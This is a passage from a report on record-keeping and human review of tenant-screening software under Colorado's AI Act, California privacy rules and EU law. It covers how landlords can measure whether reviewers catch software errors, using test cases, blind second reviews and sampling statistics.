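If the vendor later finds that a version counted dismissed cases as evictions, a landlord who recorded version numbers can find everyone that version scored. The version number could also matter in court, because under the Colorado General Assembly's Act, courts hearing claims under state discrimination law decide how much of the fault belongs to the landlord and how much to the software developer. A landlord who can show which version it used, and that it followed the vendor's instructions, has evidence about the vendor's share.

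### What Colorado requires providers to keep

Colorado's Act requires providers to keep the records "reasonably necessary" to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after the decision. For Price's refusal, that means until at least 14 January 2030. If he asks for a review and the landlord decides again in March, counting from March is safer. The records may include software versions, changelogs (lists of changes between versions) and notes on changes made to reduce risks, but the Act doesn't list the fields.

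Developers must also keep their version records for three years, but the three years start when they create each record. Suppose a vendor writes the notes for version 6.2 in January 2027 and a landlord uses that version until December 2028. The vendor may delete the notes in January 2030, but the landlord must be able to account for its last decisions until December 2031, so it should save its own copy.

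The Colorado Department of Law's August draft was more specific about reviews on request. The provider would have had to record:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training
- the times of the review
- the primary evidence available to her
- her access to information about the software
- whether she approved, modified or overrode the output
- her written justification

The word "available" is a weakness in the draft, because a reviewer may have the court file available and still confirm a refusal in 20 seconds without reading it. The draft also didn't ask for a provisional judgement. National Law Review's summary of the adopted rules doesn't cover these fields, so landlords should check the adopted text.

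The August draft would also have let an applicant ask for all the personal data used in the decision, including the score, and for the name of every source. The landlord in Price's case would have had to name both the court and the data broker.

Records of prior review also help answer a different legal question, which is whether the software influenced the decision at all. According to Legal 500, speakers at the October hearing disagreed about cases in which a person working independently reaches the same result as the software, and some asked what evidence would prove independence. In Price's case, the best evidence would be the record showing that the judgement was saved a minute before the score was opened.

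A provider that declines a review as commercially unreasonable also needs records, because the adopted rules require it to support that decision with specific evidence. Useful evidence would include the number of requests, the time past reviews took, price quotes from outside reviewers, and the reason a review couldn't help this applicant. Accurate figures will often weaken the provider's case. For example, twenty requests a year at 25 minutes each take about eight hours, which costs $250 at $30 an hour. For a loss as severe as losing a home, the August draft would have accepted only proof that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

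The usual 60 days to fix a violation won't help a landlord whose records are missing, because the landlord can't honestly create timestamps after the fact.

### California and Europe

California's privacy regulations require businesses to keep records of consumers' requests and how they responded for at least 24 months. If an applicant asks how a covered landlord used software in her case, the landlord must disclose the output, the outcome, and how it will use the output in future decisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Before using the software, the landlord must assess what it does, what personal information it processes, and how it might affect people, according to Mondaq. A large landlord that claims to be outside these rules because its staff make the decisions also needs good records, because it may have to prove that the staff did more than pass on a score.

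The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance and to delete personal data they no longer need, but it sets no fixed period for keeping records. The EU AI Act will require organisations using high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. A housing agency that keeps only these logs may still be unable to prove that a person took a meaningful part in a decision, because the logs may not show what the reviewer read or why she agreed.

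### Keeping records about people who never became tenants

A review record may describe an applicant's debts, criminal charges or disability, and the landlord may keep it for years after turning that person away. It may also describe someone who never applied. When the reviewer in the earlier example cleared Ana Maria Torres of the Pueblo eviction, she had to note that it belonged to another Ana Torres, who doesn't know the record exists.

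Colorado's August draft imposed duties that were hard to reconcile. A provider had to keep a record of the evidence available to the reviewer, including whatever the applicant supplied. But it could process documents supporting a correction only to judge whether the data was accurate, and the draft defined processing to include storage. A landlord who kept an applicant's payslip for three years to meet the record-keeping duty might therefore have broken the limit on processing.

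For approvals, the reviewer can describe a document instead of copying it, for example "payslip of 31 December, gross monthly pay $5,900, seen 10:09". A later checker can't tell from a description whether the reviewer misread the payslip, so for refusals the landlord should keep copies where the law allows, encrypt them, and restrict access to the people who handle complaints and audits. Leasing staff shouldn't use the file to screen the same person again.

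Three years is a reasonable time for most American landlords to keep review records. It covers the two years people generally have to sue under the Fair Housing Act, but people can sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act up to five years after a violation. A landlord could delete the copied documents after three years and keep a short summary of the decision for two more.

### Why the override rate says little

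The easiest figure to take from these records is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers overturn. If reviewers overturn 20 of 1,000 proposed refusals, the rate is 2 percent. The table shows three situations that produce this rate.

| Situation | Wrong refusals proposed | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software and attentive reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 of 980 |
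| Less accurate software and reviewers who miss most errors | 80 | 20 | 60 of 980 |
| Less accurate software and reviewers who overturn only correct refusals | 80 | 0 | 80 of 980 |

A high rate is just as ambiguous, because the software may be poor or the reviewers may be overturning sound decisions. A sudden change is more informative. If the rate falls from 8 percent to 2 percent in a month and the software hasn't changed, the manager should find out whether the reviewers have too many cases.

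### Better measures of a reviewer's work

A provider can measure the catch rate directly by placing test cases with known errors in the queue. One file might contain a court record for someone with a different birth date, and another might contain an eviction case that the judge dismissed. If reviewers correct 35 of 50 such errors, their catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 57 to 83 percent. The queue also needs test cases in which refusal is right, because a reviewer who overturned every refusal would otherwise get a perfect score.

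Reviewers should know that the provider uses test cases, but not which files are tests. The applicants should be invented so that no real person is waiting for a decision, and someone has to be ready to answer when a reviewer phones an applicant. Test cases work best for checking whether reviewers catch factual errors. The provider can't use them to judge how well reviewers handle predictions, because there is no real tenant whose later rent payments could be compared with the prediction.

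In a blind second review, another person decides a real case again without seeing the score or the first decision. The provider should include some approvals and overturned refusals, or the second reviewer will know that a colleague refused everyone in the pile. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person should settle the case with outside evidence, such as a call to the court, because the second reviewer can also be wrong.

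Review times help landlords find cases worth checking. A landlord could recheck every refusal that a reviewer confirmed in under two minutes or without opening the court file. The landlord shouldn't reward long reviews, because staff can leave a file open while they do something else.

An average can hide unequal treatment, so the provider should also compare results by race, disability and other protected characteristics where it lawfully has the data. Many private landlords don't collect this data. They could ask applicants to volunteer it on a separate form that reviewers never see, although applicants who answer may differ from those who don't.

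### When 16 of 200 refusals turn out to be wrong

Suppose a landlord draws 200 upheld refusals at random for blind second review and finds 16 of them wrong. The error rate is 8 percent, and the usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval of

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200) = 0.08 ± 0.038

or roughly 4 to 12 percent. If the landlord upheld 2,400 refusals during the period, it probably turned away between about 100 and 280 people by mistake. The true number could be higher, because the second reviewers may have missed some errors too.

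This is a poor result. In the earlier example, 8 percent of the software's proposed refusals were wrong before review. If reviewers had caught half of those errors, about 4 percent of the upheld refusals would be wrong, which is at the bottom of the interval. If the same software produced these refusals, the reviewers are probably catching fewer than half of the errors and may be catching almost none.

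The landlord should first tell the 16 applicants about the mistake and offer each a suitable flat if one is available. It should then sort the errors by cause. If ten are false matches from the same data broker, the landlord should recheck every refusal that relied on that broker, including those outside the sample.

Until the causes of the errors are fixed, a second person should check each refusal before it goes out. With the invented values used earlier, this check is worth doing at an 8 percent error rate, though it helps less if the remaining errors are harder to spot.

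After making changes, the landlord should check another sample of 200 refusals. If 12 are wrong, the improvement from 8 percent to 6 percent could easily be due to chance. If only six are wrong, the changes have probably helped.

The same sample may be too small to compare groups. Suppose 40 of the 200 applicants are Black and six of them were wrongly refused, compared with ten of the other 160. The error rates are 15 percent and about 6 percent, but the true rate for Black applicants could plausibly be from 4 to 26 percent. The landlord should recheck more refusals of Black applicants before concluding whether reviewers treat the groups differently.

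### When findings should change the rule

| Finding | What the provider should do |
|---|---|
| The same serious error recurs and the vendor hasn't fixed it | Suspend the output |
| Reviewers with training and full records still miss nearly all the test errors | Suspend the output |
| An automatic output causes harm that people can't undo or don't contest in time | Move it to prior review |
| Very few outputs are wrong before review, even at the top of the interval | Consider releasing it from prior review |
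| The vendor changes the software in a way that could affect results | Restore prior review until a new sample is complete |

A provider should require much less evidence to tighten review than to relax it. Three eviction filings caused by the same ledger fault are enough reason to stop automatic referrals that day, because waiting for a large sample would mean more wrongful filings.

To decide whether to release an output, the provider needs the software's error rate before review, so it should count the errors that reviewers corrected as well as those they missed. If it looks only at refusals that reviewers upheld, bad software can appear safe because reviewers corrected many of its errors.

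A small sample without errors isn't enough either. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. With the earlier values, reviewing refusals costs more than the harm it prevents when fewer than about 5 percent are wrong, so the landlord would need at least 60 cases without an error. If a wrongful refusal does $10,000 of harm, the threshold falls to about 1.5 percent and the landlord needs 200 such cases.

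Renewal increases are better candidates for exemption from review than refusals, because a tenant can contest an increase before it takes effect. If a landlord reviews every increase above 5 percent and finds almost no errors between 5 and 7 percent, it could raise the review threshold to 7 percent. It should still audit the increases it no longer reviews in advance and let tenants ask for a review.

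Any new version of the software weakens the evidence gathered on earlier versions. Colorado's Act requires developers to tell providers about updates that are likely to materially affect the outputs, and a landlord who receives such a notice can start a new sample.

### Who checks the reviewers from outside

RealPage's monitor and the experts in SafeRent's settlement are there to examine the software and its data, but they don't have to re-decide a sample of leasing agents' cases.

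Colorado's Act doesn't require providers to measure their reviewers' errors. Each January, starting in 2028, the attorney general must tell the legislature how many enforcement actions he has brought and how many chances to correct violations he has offered, but these counts won't show whether reviewers correct wrong outputs. The reporting duty expires at the start of 2030.

Providers may also hesitate to measure errors because the results could be used against them. The attorney general doesn't have to offer time for correction when a company knowingly or repeatedly breaks the law, and an audit that a landlord ignored would be good evidence that it knew its reviews were ineffective. Crenshaw asked the Department to say that "knowingly" and "repeatedly" refer to systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. That reading is sensible for audits because it would protect a landlord who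 finds and fixes mistakes but not one who ignores the results. A regulator could then request 200 upheld refusals from a large landlord and have its own staff decide them again, without first having to prove that any one applicant was harmed.
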